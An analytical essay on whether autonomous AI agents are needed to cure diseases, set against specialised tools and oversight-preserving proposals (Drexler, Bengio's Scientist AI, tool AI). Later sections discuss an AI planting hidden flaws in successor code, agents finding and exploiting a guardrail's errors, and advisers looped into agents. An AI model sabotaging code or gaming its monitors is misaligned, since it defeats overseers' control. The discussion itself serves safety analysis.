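Neither of Anthropic's main experiments needed an AI expert in most fields. Claude had to write code, read papers and run specialised software, but it stayed within molecular biology. Some breadth probably helped it in the search for ART to recognise that the repeats resembled CRISPR and know where to look for similar systems, but a biologist who studies how microbes fight viruses would know that too. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether AI will connect distant fields, as Amodei hopes, and VenusFactory2 suggests that a narrower agent may sometimes do better.

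Autonomy mainly saved labour in the protein campaign. A team of designers could have made the same kinds of decisions, but would have taken longer and might not have had time for all 15 targets. The case for autonomy is stronger in the search for ART, because the agent followed up something nobody had told it to look for.

But a general model could notice such things with much less autonomy. A laboratory could write a simple program that gave the model the DNA around each of the 200,000 enzyme clusters and had it flag anything unusual. People would then decide which results to pursue. If each cluster required 5,000 tokens, the search would use a billion tokens, almost five times as many as Anthropic's agents used. On these figures, the agents used far fewer tokens by choosing where to look, but a company or a well-funded institute could afford to search every cluster.

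Such a program would still need scale, since no team of biologists could read the DNA around 200,000 clusters in a day. These experiments support scale more clearly than the other two properties. Scale also quickly makes laboratory work the bottleneck. Altae-Tran and colleagues had found 188 new systems without agents by 2023 and studied only four of them closely. A thousand more agents could produce a much longer list, but biologists would learn little from most of it unless they could also run many more experiments or tell in advance which entries mattered.

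The agents found ART in less than a day. Anthropic updated its announcement five weeks after publishing it, and still described the system's function as unknown.

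## Which of the promised benefits need a general agent

An enzyme with an unknown function does not help any patients yet, and Amodei's forecast is ultimately about patients. Amodei makes seven predictions about physical health and adds one about mental illness:

- Infectious disease: medicine reliably prevents and treats nearly all natural infections. Drug-resistant strains that evolve in hospitals might hold out.
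- Cancer: most of it disappears, with deaths and new cases falling by 95% or more.
- Genetic disease: embryo screening prevents most of it, and a safer successor to CRISPR cures most people who already have it. Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to go.
- Alzheimer's: doctors can prevent it, perhaps by fairly simple means once someone understands the cause.
- Most other illnesses, including diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease: treatment improves.
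- "Biological freedom": people fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction.
- Lifespan: it doubles, to about 150 years.
- Mental illness: most of it becomes curable, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. Everyday problems such as poor concentration go too.

Three questions help to show which of these need a general agent:

1. Is there a well-defined problem, with plenty of data and a quick way to score answers? If so, a specialised tool can probably do much of the work, as AlphaFold did.
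2. Does progress depend on someone connecting many fields and planning over months? Agents have most to offer here, although teams of people do this kind of work too.
3. Is the main obstacle scientific at all? If patients are waiting for trials, money, delivery or consent, a cleverer AI of either kind may change little.

The answers often differ for different parts of the same disease, and cancer is the clearest example.

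### Cancer: finding it and curing it

Specialised tools are very well suited to reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Hospitals have millions of old images and records of which women turned out to have cancer, so a developer can train a program on some of them and quickly check how many cancers it finds in the rest.

Researchers in Sweden tested such a program by randomly assigning 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The program sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, and radiologists without it detected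 73.8%. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

This is a real benefit from a tool that does one narrow task, but the trial does not show how many lives it saves. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group. Most of the 80 or so extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find those early, but others might never have harmed anyone.

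The program's results also still need checking. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested an AI system on about 116,000 cases from five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader found 7.54. But it would have called back 6.5% of the women for more tests instead of 5.5%, or roughly five more false alarms for each additional cancer found.

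*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence for AI that flags abnormalities in breast screening and colonoscopy. Even so, England has started its own £10 million breast screening trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and that the health service will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the present system. The software was ready for a large trial in 2021, so women in England will have waited at least eight years for it, for reasons that have little to do with how intelligent it is.

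Better screening alone would fall far short of Amodei's 95%. Zhang reports that breast screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year in Britain. If AI raised that number by 29%, the same as the increase in cancers that the Swedish radiologists found, it would save about 380 more people a year. Breast cancer kills roughly 11,000 people a year in Britain, so deaths would fall by about 3%.

The rest would have to come from prevention and treatment, where the problem is much less well defined. Amodei is most excited about drugs that stop cancers very early, and he expects AI to make it practical to tailor each patient's treatment to the tumour's genome. Doctors can do this today, but it takes a lot of expert time. An AI that had read the whole cancer literature could save much of that time by suggesting treatments for an oncologist to consider. It would need broad knowledge, but the oncologist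 could still make every decision.

Tools are already helping with treatment too. Transformer reports that Moderna used fairly ordinary machine learning to develop a cancer vaccine that made headlines in August 2026, and that the vaccine's first human trial began before ChatGPT came out.

The case for agents is stronger when a cancer treatment stops working for unknown reasons. Someone then has to compare biopsies, form a theory about how the tumour became resistant, test it in cells and animals, and start again when it proves wrong. This can take months and draws on genetics, immunology and chemistry. Cancer researchers already do this work, so agents would mainly let them pursue many more theories at once. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to eliminate most cancer.

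### Treatments that exist but do not reach patients

Sickle cell disease is a much easier scientific problem. A single fault in the gene for haemoglobin, which biologists identified in the 1950s, makes red blood cells stiffen and block blood vessels. Casgevy, the CRISPR therapy that the FDA approved in 2023, compensates for the fault by restarting production of the haemoglobin that babies make before birth. Blood tests show within months whether it has worked.

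Nearly two years after the approval, though, few people had received Casgevy. CRISPR Therapeutics (2025), which developed it with Vertex, reported that doctors had referred nearly 300 patients for treatment worldwide, about 165 had completed their first cell collection, and 39 had received their edited cells. These figures include patients with beta thalassaemia, a related blood disorder.

Casgevy brought in $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). At the American list price of $2.2 million, that would pay for about 45 patients. About 100,000 Americans have sickle cell disease, and treating them all at 45 a quarter would take more than five centuries. Many have too mild a form to qualify, and the pace should keep rising, but the therapy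 is still far from changing the health of a population.

The treatment itself is now a bigger obstacle than regulation. In July, the FDA (2026) extended its approval of Casgevy to children as young as two. Pinching (2026) reports in *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* that Britain authorised the therapy for children aged 5 to 11 and that the health service in England agreed to pay for it. But doctors still have to collect the patient's blood stem cells, send them away for editing, and use chemotherapy to destroy the cells in the bone marrow before returning the edited ones. The process takes months and can leave the patient infertile. Some people with the disease reasonably decline it, and parents have to make that choice for children as young as two.

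Better science could remove much of this burden. If doctors could edit the stem cells inside the body, patients would need neither the cell collection nor the chemotherapy. Intellia, another gene-editing company, has had success in a late-stage trial of a CRISPR drug for a rare swelling disorder, according to BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*. That drug works inside the body, but it edits liver cells, which are much easier to reach than bone marrow. Designing particles that reach the right cells is a good task for specialised models, because laboratories can test thousands of designs in animals and measure where they end up. Smaller editing proteins, such as those Zhang's team found in viruses, might also help.

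An agent could add more for very rare diseases. There are thousands of them, and each may need a slightly different edit for a handful of patients. Someone has to choose the edit, check that it will not damage other genes, arrange the safety tests and prepare the documents for regulators. BioPharma Dive reports that the FDA has set out a roadmap for testing such personalised therapies. If an agent could do most of this work for each patient, a small team might treat hundreds of children a year instead of a few, though it would still have to find the money to make each therapy.

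Amodei's other proposal for genetic disease, embryo screening, already works for couples who know they carry a serious single-gene disorder. But it requires IVF, which is expensive and physically demanding, and some couples object to choosing between embryos. Cheaper IVF would probably prevent more genetic disease than a more intelligent AI would.

### Malaria and the limits of a better vaccine

Infectious disease has a similar gap between inventing something and getting it to people. Amodei thinks mRNA technology points towards "vaccines for anything", and vaccine design includes well-defined problems. For example, a model can predict which parts of a parasite's proteins an antibody could bind to, and a laboratory can test the prediction within weeks. For malaria, researchers can infect vaccinated volunteers under medical supervision and treat them at once if they fall ill. An early trial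 of a new malaria vaccine can therefore produce a result in about a month.

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. The two vaccines in use give only partial protection, and children need four doses. Amodei points out that a single-dose vaccine would be much easier to distribute. Specialised tools could help to design one. Agents might help to plan the vaccination campaign, which involves disease modelling, transport and local politics, but health workers would still have to reach every village.

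He also suggests using gene drives to avoid the distribution problem. These are genetic changes that spread through a wild mosquito population until it collapses, so a few releases could replace millions of injections. But nobody who lives in the area could opt out. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government stopped a research project that had been working towards gene-drive mosquitoes. Greater intelligence can't substitute for permission, although an AI might find a method that people object to less.

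Amodei accepts that completely eradicating infectious diseases depends on reducing poverty and inequality. Drug-resistant bacteria are a different problem because they keep evolving, so medicine will need new antibiotics indefinitely. Specialised models are good at searching for promising molecules. The bigger obstacle is funding the development of new antibiotics, which rarely make a profit.

### Heart disease, weight and control over the body

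Amodei expects most other chronic illnesses to be easier than cancer or Alzheimer's, and medicine has made great progress against them without general agents. He notes that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half.

This is partly because researchers have a good early measurement. Lowering LDL cholesterol reduces heart attacks, and a blood test can detect the change within weeks. Statins already lower it cheaply, but many people stop taking them. CRISPR Therapeutics is developing a possible replacement, CTX310, which edits a liver gene once and is meant to lower cholesterol and other blood fats permanently. The company reported positive results from a phase 1 trial in November 2025. Researchers can quickly see whether the edit lowers cholesterol, but they will need years to learn whether a permanent change is safe in people who might otherwise have stayed healthy for decades.

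Existing medicines would prevent many more deaths if more people took them. Only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control, although effective pills are old and cheap. A chatbot that reminded patients to take their pills and answered their questions could help, and so could a nurse or a lower price.

Control over weight is the part of Amodei's "biological freedom" that is closest to being achieved. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. Biologists developed them through decades of conventional research, and chemists are still improving them. Weight-loss drugs are easy to evaluate because a trial can measure the result by weighing people. The remaining problems are mostly cost, side effects and that people tend to regain the weight when they stop taking the drugs. None of this obviously needs a general agent.

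The rest of the promise is hard to assess because Amodei does not say what full control over appearance or reproduction would include. He could mean anything from curing baldness to making eggs from skin cells. Regulators would also want strong evidence of safety, especially for reproduction, where much of the risk falls on a child who cannot consent. Agents might speed up the biological research, but most people might prefer a slower pace.

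### Alzheimer's and ageing

Neither kind of AI has an easy way to make progress on Alzheimer's. Amodei calls it exactly the type of problem that better measurement tools can solve, but he admits that nobody understands how the protein beta-amyloid contributes to it. The drug lecanemab clears amyloid from the brain very effectively, but in an 18-month trial of about 1,800 people it slowed decline by only 27%. Patients may have received it too late, or amyloid may be only a small part of the cause.

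A specialised tool could design a better antibody against amyloid, but it could not show whether amyloid is the right target for treating Alzheimer's. Nobody knows what causes the disease, so there are no correct answers to train the tool on.

Among the diseases on Amodei's list, Alzheimer's gives agents the best opportunity to help. The evidence is spread across genetics, immunology, sleep research and the study of infections, and few people know all of these fields well. One promising clue came from Wales, where people born just before 2 September 1933 were never eligible for a shingles vaccine and people born just after were. Pascal Geldsetzer's group at Stanford compared the two groups and estimated in 2025 that the vaccine prevented about a fifth of new dementia diagnoses over seven years. They used ordinary statistics and existing records. An agent could search many countries' health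 records for hundreds of similar natural experiments, which would provide evidence quickly even though the disease develops slowly.

Researchers would then have to test the best ideas in people. If a prevention trial takes five years, only two can run in succession in a decade. Amodei writes that medicine will need "a few tries", and even three would take 15 years. Researchers could instead test 20 ideas at once, but they would need tens of thousands of healthy volunteers and enough funding. Agents could raise the chance that one of the first ideas is right, without making any single trial much shorter. A blood test that reliably predicted memory loss would help far more, and specialised tools might find one as easily as agents would.

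Ageing is harder still, because there is no known treatment to improve. Amodei's evidence that a lifespan of 150 is possible is that drugs have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not how to alter a human to do the same. Even if the 50% gain in rats carried over fully to people, it would extend a lifespan of 80 years only to 120.

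An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A drug that halved the risk at every age would give a 70-year-old the same risk of dying as a 62-year-old has now, and would add about eight years of life. Adding 70 years this way would require halving the risk almost nine times, which would make it more than 400 times lower. The alternative is to slow ageing itself so that the risk takes much longer to double, but nobody has shown how to do that in humans.

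By the same figures, a trial could confirm a strong first drug against ageing in well under ten years, which partly supports Amodei. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If a drug immediately halved that rate, a trial would need only about 87 deaths to show it, which would take around a year and a half with 4,000 volunteers. But the drug would add eight years of life rather than 70, so researchers would have to find several more that worked on top of it. Drugs that people must take from middle age would also need much longer trials.

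Agents could also plan many more experiments on short-lived animals. But people would still have to do much of the handling because, as Kimmel told Transformer, robots struggle with laboratory biology.

### Mental illness

The cause of mental illness is unknown, but treatments can be tested fairly quickly. An antidepressant trial usually lasts six to eight weeks. However, researchers mostly measure improvement by asking patients how they feel, and many patients improve on a placebo. No blood test or scan can reliably diagnose depression. A specialised tool can therefore learn from many patients, but only with poor measurements of what is wrong with them.

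Amodei expects progress by four routes: new drugs, better ways to measure and alter brain cells, lessons from artificial neural networks, and behavioural treatment. The second is closest to his past research, which involved building probes to record small groups of neurons. Such methods are powerful in mice, but they often require opening the skull, and optogenetics also requires adding a gene to the brain cells. Few people with depression would agree to that. A way to record individual neurons through an intact skull would be the kind of major discovery he hopes AI will make, but nobody knows whether it is physically possible.

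A more unusual idea is to apply lessons from artificial networks to psychiatry. Researchers can inspect every part of an AI system and repeat an experiment on it as often as they like. Amodei mentions that scientists found a mechanism in AI systems and later rediscovered it in the brains of mice. This approach doesn't require agents, but it does require someone who understands both AI and psychiatry, and few people do. A general agent might help a lot here, but it might also produce many elegant theories that no one could test in a patient.

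The behavioural route needs the least new science. Amodei imagines an "AI coach" that learns how a person behaves and helps them do better. Chatbots, which have broad abilities but little autonomy, can already hold coaching conversations. Trials are needed to find out whether this helps people with serious illness, and they can be fairly short.

He is much less certain about conditions that involve the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities. He also hopes that embryo screening could prevent mental illness, but notes that many genes contribute to each condition and that parents might unknowingly select against good traits too. All his estimates for mental illness start from a guess that human scientists would cure or prevent most of it within 100 years. Psychiatry's record supports that guess much less strongly than falling death rates support his cancer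 forecast.

### Poverty and government

Amodei's essay also covers poverty, peace and government, and he is less confident about these. He doubts that AI can fix poor economies as reliably as it can invent technologies, because so much depends on corruption and other human constraints. He calls annual growth of 20% in developing countries a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to expect AI to benefit democracy or peace in particular, since it can help both sides of a conflict. He describes his proposals for better government as somewhat vague and perhaps "unrealistically utopian". People disagree about what a good result would be in these areas, so there is no neutral way to score one, and Amodei does not think governments should hand their economic policy to an AI. These are reasons not to rely on agents here, even though the goals require someone to connect many fields.

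### The medical benefits compared

The case for agents is strongest for Alzheimer's, ageing and mental illness, where no one knows what a treatment should target, but these are also the areas with the least evidence that any AI could deliver the promised benefits within ten years. In the table, a judgement is firm if it rests on existing treatments or trials.

| Benefit | Main obstacle | What tools could do | What agents might add | How firm the judgement is |
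|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Money, delivery and public consent | Design vaccines and antibiotics | Plan campaigns, track resistant strains | Fairly firm |
| Cancer | Tumours vary and become resistant, trials are slow | Read scans, help to design vaccines and drugs | Investigate why treatments fail | Firm for screening, weak for cures |
| Genetic disease | Cost, harsh treatment, reaching the right cells | Design better editors and delivery particles | Adapt therapies to thousands of rare mutations | Firm for sickle cell disease, moderate for others |
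| Alzheimer's | Unknown cause, slow endpoints | Find biomarkers, design drugs once there is a target | Connect clues across fields and health records | Weak |
| Other chronic illness | Cost, and patients who stop treatment | Improve drugs and doses | Probably little that is essential | Fairly firm |
| Control over one's own biology | Safety in healthy people, cost and consent | Improve weight-loss drugs | Unclear, because the goal is vague | Firm for weight, weak for the rest |
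| Doubled lifespan | No known method, very slow endpoints | Look for biomarkers of ageing | Search widely for ways to slow ageing | Very weak |
| Mental illness | Unknown causes, poor measurements of the living brain | Find patterns in genes and symptoms | Link psychiatry, genetics and neuroscience | Very weak |

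## Proposals to gain the benefits without autonomous general agents

Alzheimer's is a hard test for any plan that avoids agents, because nobody knows what a drug for it should target. Researchers trying to prevent the disease have to compare clues from many fields, decide which to follow, and revise their ideas for years. Eric Drexler, Yoshua Bengio and the Future of Life Institute have each proposed a way to use very capable AI for such work while people stay in charge. Drexler and Bengio would both allow AI extremely broad knowledge, so they are trying to avoid open-ended autonomy rather than generality.

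### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future in which a growing collection of AI "services" can do almost any task, but no single system has to do them all. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition includes superhuman translation but excludes a system that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep growing without a general agent in control.

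In an Alzheimer's project, one service might list possible causes from the scientific literature, another might look for evidence in health records, and a third might design molecules once the team had a target. A planning service could set out the options with their costs and risks. People would choose which cause to pursue, set a budget for each task and decide whether to test a drug in patients. Drexler thinks human oversight adds value to such work, and argues that general agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what services could provide.

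Drexler's proposal leaves room for AI to work alone on short tasks. By LessWrong's definition, the search in which Anthropic's agents found ART was arguably a service, since people had set its subject and it took less than a day. A laboratory could order a hundred such searches without handing over the whole project. Drexler and Amodei therefore disagree more about who should link such tasks into a research programme lasting years than about whether AI should work alone for a few days.

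*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Drexler overlooked foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The post interprets him as expecting developers to train a separate model from scratch for each task. Drexler has since applied his ideas to language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. This updates his theory but makes the services harder to restrict, because a laboratory that licenses a language model to summarise papers already has most of what it needs to build a general agent.

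### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on modern AI, proposes building one very knowledgeable system with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. The system states its answers as probabilities and keeps no memory between questions.

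An Alzheimer's project would repeat four steps:

1. The system gives a probability to each theory of what causes the disease.
2. It proposes experiments that would help to tell the theories apart.
3. People choose some of the experiments and carry them out.
4. The results join the data, and the probabilities change.

Bengio and colleagues judge an experiment by its information gain, which is the uncertainty about the theories before the experiment minus the average uncertainty expected after it. If each theory has a probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

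H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose two theories are equally likely, that amyloid causes Alzheimer's and that an infection does. The uncertainty about which is right is then 1 bit. An experiment that would give the same result under both theories would not reduce it. An experiment that would come out positive 90% of the time under the amyloid theory and 10% under the infection theory would reduce it by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. Nobody could list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train another network to generate them, producing the more informative ones more often.

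This is a detailed plan for choosing the next experiment, the job Amodei most wants agents to do. But ranking experiments by information gain ignores cost and time, so a five-year trial could outrank a one-month test. Researchers could correct for that fairly easily, but they would find it harder to notice that the true cause of Alzheimer's was missing from the list of theories.

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors to build the system, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical argument for safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Bengio and his colleagues would never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its answers, and they would label most text as something a person said, so that the system learns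 to treat "someone wrote that this drug works" differently from "this drug works".

Under certain assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because a dangerous one would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. If a plot required 20 particular wrong answers, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 100 billion billion. Real errors are often related, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that training does not push them in the same harmful direction. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling has to achieve but do not provide a finished method for doing it.

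In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says it expects its system to propose hypotheses in medicine and other fields. Nobody has yet used it to develop a drug. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), a summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. Building a model as large as today's leading ones would cost billions. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September, which is several times its initial funding but far less than such a model would cost.

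### Tool AI and the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, argues for "tool AI". In Keep the Future Human's chapter *Engineering the future*, the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, sets two conditions for keeping such tools under control. People must make the important decisions, and if any part of a system acts by itself, its makers must state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure.

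Aguirre hopes mathematical proofs can provide some of these guarantees, an idea he credits to several researchers, including Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute. In an Alzheimer's project, engineers might prove that a robot laboratory could not order a chemical without a scientist's approval. The proof would cover only the software, so it could not show that the resulting drug was safe for patients.

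Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who runs the institute's Futures Program, gives its most direct answer to promises about disease. According to the show notes for the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she thinks biology's complexity, poor data and badly designed incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. In her March 2026 essay, she writes that today's AI already fills real gaps in drug development. *The Roadmap Forward*, which accompanies the essay, proposes expanding the use of current tools, giving more patients access to the best existing cancer care, and removing the structural obstacles to both.

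This is a sensible plan for cancer over the next decade, since many patients would benefit from treatments that already exist. It offers less to people at risk of Alzheimer's, because no existing treatment prevents the disease. Javorsky's conclusion also suits her employer, much as Amodei's forecast suits his company.

The proposals differ most in how long AI may work before a person has to step in:

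| Proposal | AI's part in an Alzheimer's project | What people decide | When the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Search records, design molecules, plan options | Which cause to pursue, and each task's budget | When the task's time or money runs out |
| Scientist AI | Weigh theories, propose experiments | Which experiments to run | After each answer |
| Tool AI | Any step that has a purpose-built tool | Every important step | At limits its makers can guarantee |

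### Who would coordinate the tools

The most practical objection to all these proposals is that someone has to coordinate the tools. A project that ran fifty tools in sequence would have 49 points at which someone had to check one tool's output and prepare it for the next. If each took a specialist half a day, this would add up to about five working weeks, and few people know all fifty tools well enough to do it. Anthropic's partners at the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which both run large biology laboratories, say agents help with this coordination. As partners they are not neutral, but the binder campaign supports their claim, since the agent there mostly saved specialists' time.

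Once a laboratory has settled on a sequence of tools, ordinary software can run them in a fixed order. That doesn't help much when the sequence keeps changing, as it would in a search for the cause of Alzheimer's. A better proposal is to have a general system coordinate the tools while people approve its main steps. Drexler expects that asking people for advice will often be cheap and effective.

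How much human approval slows a project depends on the kind of project. Suppose an agent could finish a computing task in 48 hours without stopping, but it pauses ten times and waits four hours each time for a person to reply. The task then takes 88 hours, nearly twice as long. In a 12-year drug project, 100 pauses of a whole day would add only about 2%. Requiring approval would therefore slow a protein design campaign a lot but barely delay the development of a medicine.

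If AI cut the project to two years, pauses would delay it proportionally more, because the same 100 days would add about 14%. Experts would also have trouble reviewing the work of millions of copies of an AI system. Still, a laboratory can keep most of the labour savings and make the main decisions itself. It would need a general system to do so, so this is an argument for human control but not for relying on specialised tools alone.

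### General systems as toolmakers

Amodei suggests in footnote 14 of his essay that general AI could help biologists build specialised tools like AlphaFold faster. If he is right, anyone who wants medicine to rely on specialised tools has a reason to want general AI as well.

Drexler and Bengio largely agree, and neither thinks an AI that develops other AI systems has to be an agent with lasting goals. Drexler's collection of AI services includes one that develops others. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general Scientist AI to train narrow systems. These would inherit some of its ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but their knowledge would be limited to the relevant field.

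Building a tool is also a job with a clear end. A laboratory could use a general system for a month to build a program that predicts how drugs enter the brain, test the program on measurements the system had never seen, and then use the program for years without the system. People would have to supervise the general system closely only for that month.

Researchers would still have to trust the narrow program that an AI had built. Bengio worries that an untrustworthy AI could plant hidden flaws in the code of its successors, and such an AI could presumably do the same in a biology program. Testing would catch a program that was often wrong, but might miss one that failed only on a few unusual molecules. Still, a narrow program has fewer ways to cause harm than a general agent.

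Footnote 14 gives a good reason to develop general AI but a weaker reason to make it autonomous, because a team of engineers using a general model as an assistant could also build tools. An autonomous system might build many more, but only where suitable data existed.

### Turning an adviser into an agent

In an interview recorded in April 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested to Bengio that an adviser with no goals might soon become an agent. Someone could ask Scientist AI how likely each of several actions was to achieve a goal, take the most promising one, report what happened and ask again. The system would then be choosing the steps of a long project. Bengio and colleagues had acknowledged in 2025 that feeding the system's answers and new observations into its next question would turn it into an agent.

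Bengio told Wiblin that he now intends to do something like this himself. LawZero would first use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' harmful actions, and later build an "agentic Scientist AI" with the same kind of safety guarantees. His reason was that the world is demanding agents.

The danger is that an agent searching for plans that score well will also be good at finding the adviser's mistakes. Suppose the adviser wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A person who asked about a single harmful plan would almost certainly get a warning, but an agent that tried a million would find about 100 that the adviser approved. Bengio proposes having the system estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions where reliability is low. He would also use the same model as both agent and guardrail, so that neither could outsmart the other.

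That may work, but LawZero says its July safety argument does not cover larger agents built on top of the predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that it will work, and predicts that Scientist AI will have the same alignment failures as agents. In the meantime, the main protection is control over access. A company that runs the model on its own computers can look for customers who are feeding answers back into the model in a loop and cut them off. Once a model is public, anyone can write the loop, which is one reason Aguirre wants strict limits on what developers may release.

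That advisers can easily be converted into agents is a serious objection to the claim that advisers are safe, but it does not show that medicine needs agents. If a few lines of code can turn an adviser into a capable agent, the adviser must already have most of the knowledge and judgement that would make an agent useful in medicine.

### What slower cures would cost

If agents would bring cures sooner, choosing to wait means that more people will die. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* describes AI executives arguing that anyone who slows down an AI that could cure cancer is "essentially letting people die". A participant in the forum discussion of *The costs of caution* suggested that, even with slow trials, AI as capable as people might bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040, and might also find ways to show that drugs work without testing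 them on people.

The fair way to judge the benefit of autonomous agents is to compare them with people who have excellent tools and advisers. If those people would cure cancer in 2055 and agents would do it 15 years sooner, agents would save up to 150 million lives, given that cancer now kills about 10 million people a year. Compared with human research alone, advanced AI would gain 160 years and save about 1.6 billion lives at the same death rate.

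Javorsky replies that superintelligence would not cure cancer in the way its promoters describe, because a lack of intelligence is not the obstacle. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, when trials may be so slow that agents would be little faster than tools overall. It is less persuasive over several decades, since agents might find better ways to collect data or test drugs in that time.

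Aguirre concedes that waiting would delay cures but argues that it is still better, because almost everyone will benefit if the technology arrives later and works safely, while rushing could end in disaster for all. "Almost everyone" is a fair description if the wait is ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so the technology would come too late for roughly 7% of those now alive. The description would no longer be fair after 30 years, when around a quarter of them would have died.

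In a world of about 8.3 billion people, if waiting led to 150 million deaths, it would have to lower the chance of AI killing everyone by roughly 1.8 percentage points to save as many people as it lost. If the time needed for trials removed most of the agents' advantage, so that agents brought the cure only two years earlier, waiting would lead to 20 million deaths, and a reduction of about 0.24 points would be enough.

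Bengio says that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him. By this count, removing such a risk would save 83 million lives on average, which would justify the shorter delay but not the longer one. Counting future generations would considerably strengthen the case for waiting. But a delay saves lives only if researchers use it to make agents safer, and it may achieve little if other companies or countries go ahead anyway.

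### Restricted biology functions

Many biologists may be unable to use the most capable general systems, because Anthropic has already withheld protein design from general users for fear of biological weapons. Bengio raised the same concern in a Bloomberg interview (*AI Scientist Bengio*, 2026), saying that the power that helps design better drugs also enables uses of biology that could harm a great many people.

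The restriction is closely connected to the argument about coordination. Agents save time by replacing scarce experts, but the scarcity of experts also protects the public. Aguirre points out that a rich person who wanted chemical weapons today would struggle to find a team of chemists willing to do something so clearly wrong. An agent that could run a whole drug project might remove that obstacle.

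Specialised tools can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug design program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. But developers can judge each specialised tool separately. They could offer a program that reads mammograms to every hospital and limit one that designs viruses to approved laboratories. The developer of a general system has to separate safe requests from dangerous ones within a single product, and will probably block some legitimate research by mistake.

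Agents could still make a medical breakthrough despite the restrictions, because Anthropic can use the full system in its own laboratories and share it with approved scientists. But the restrictions make it less likely that every biologist will soon have a thousand AI agents to work with, and forecasts that assume wide use should account for that.

### Faster, or necessary

People often argue that agents are necessary with evidence that shows only that they are faster. The two claims are easy to confuse because Amodei's forecast has a deadline. If agents could find a way to prevent Alzheimer's in 9 years and people with tools and advisers would need 15, agents would be necessary for the forecast to come true but not to prevent the disease. This distinction matters a great deal when deciding whether to accept the risks of agents now, though the six-year delay would still harm the people who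 developed Alzheimer's in that time.

Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Agents do research faster | They beat people who have the same tools, the same computing and a general adviser |
| Agents bring cures sooner | Their lead survives trials, manufacturing and delivery |
| Agents are necessary | They solve important problems that such people repeatedly fail to solve |
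| Tools and advisers are enough | People who use them solve open-ended problems without an intolerable delay |
| Waiting is worth the delay | The safety gained outweighs a credible estimate of the lives lost |

Anthropic's two experiments give some support to the claim that agents do certain research faster, though neither included a team of people with the same resources. The other claims have much less evidence. Supporters of agents have not found a disease that only an agent could cure, and Bengio has not shown that Scientist AI can match a leading agent at biology.

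Biologists could test whether agents are necessary without waiting for a cure. They could set aside puzzles they had solved but not yet published, so that no AI could have learned the answers. A group of agents and a group of other biologists with tools and a general adviser would each get the raw data, with no hint about what to look for. If the agents found the answer in a week and the biologists took six months, the test would show that agents are faster. But if the biologists kept missing answers that the agents found, even after several years, Amodei would have good evidence that some discoveries need agents.
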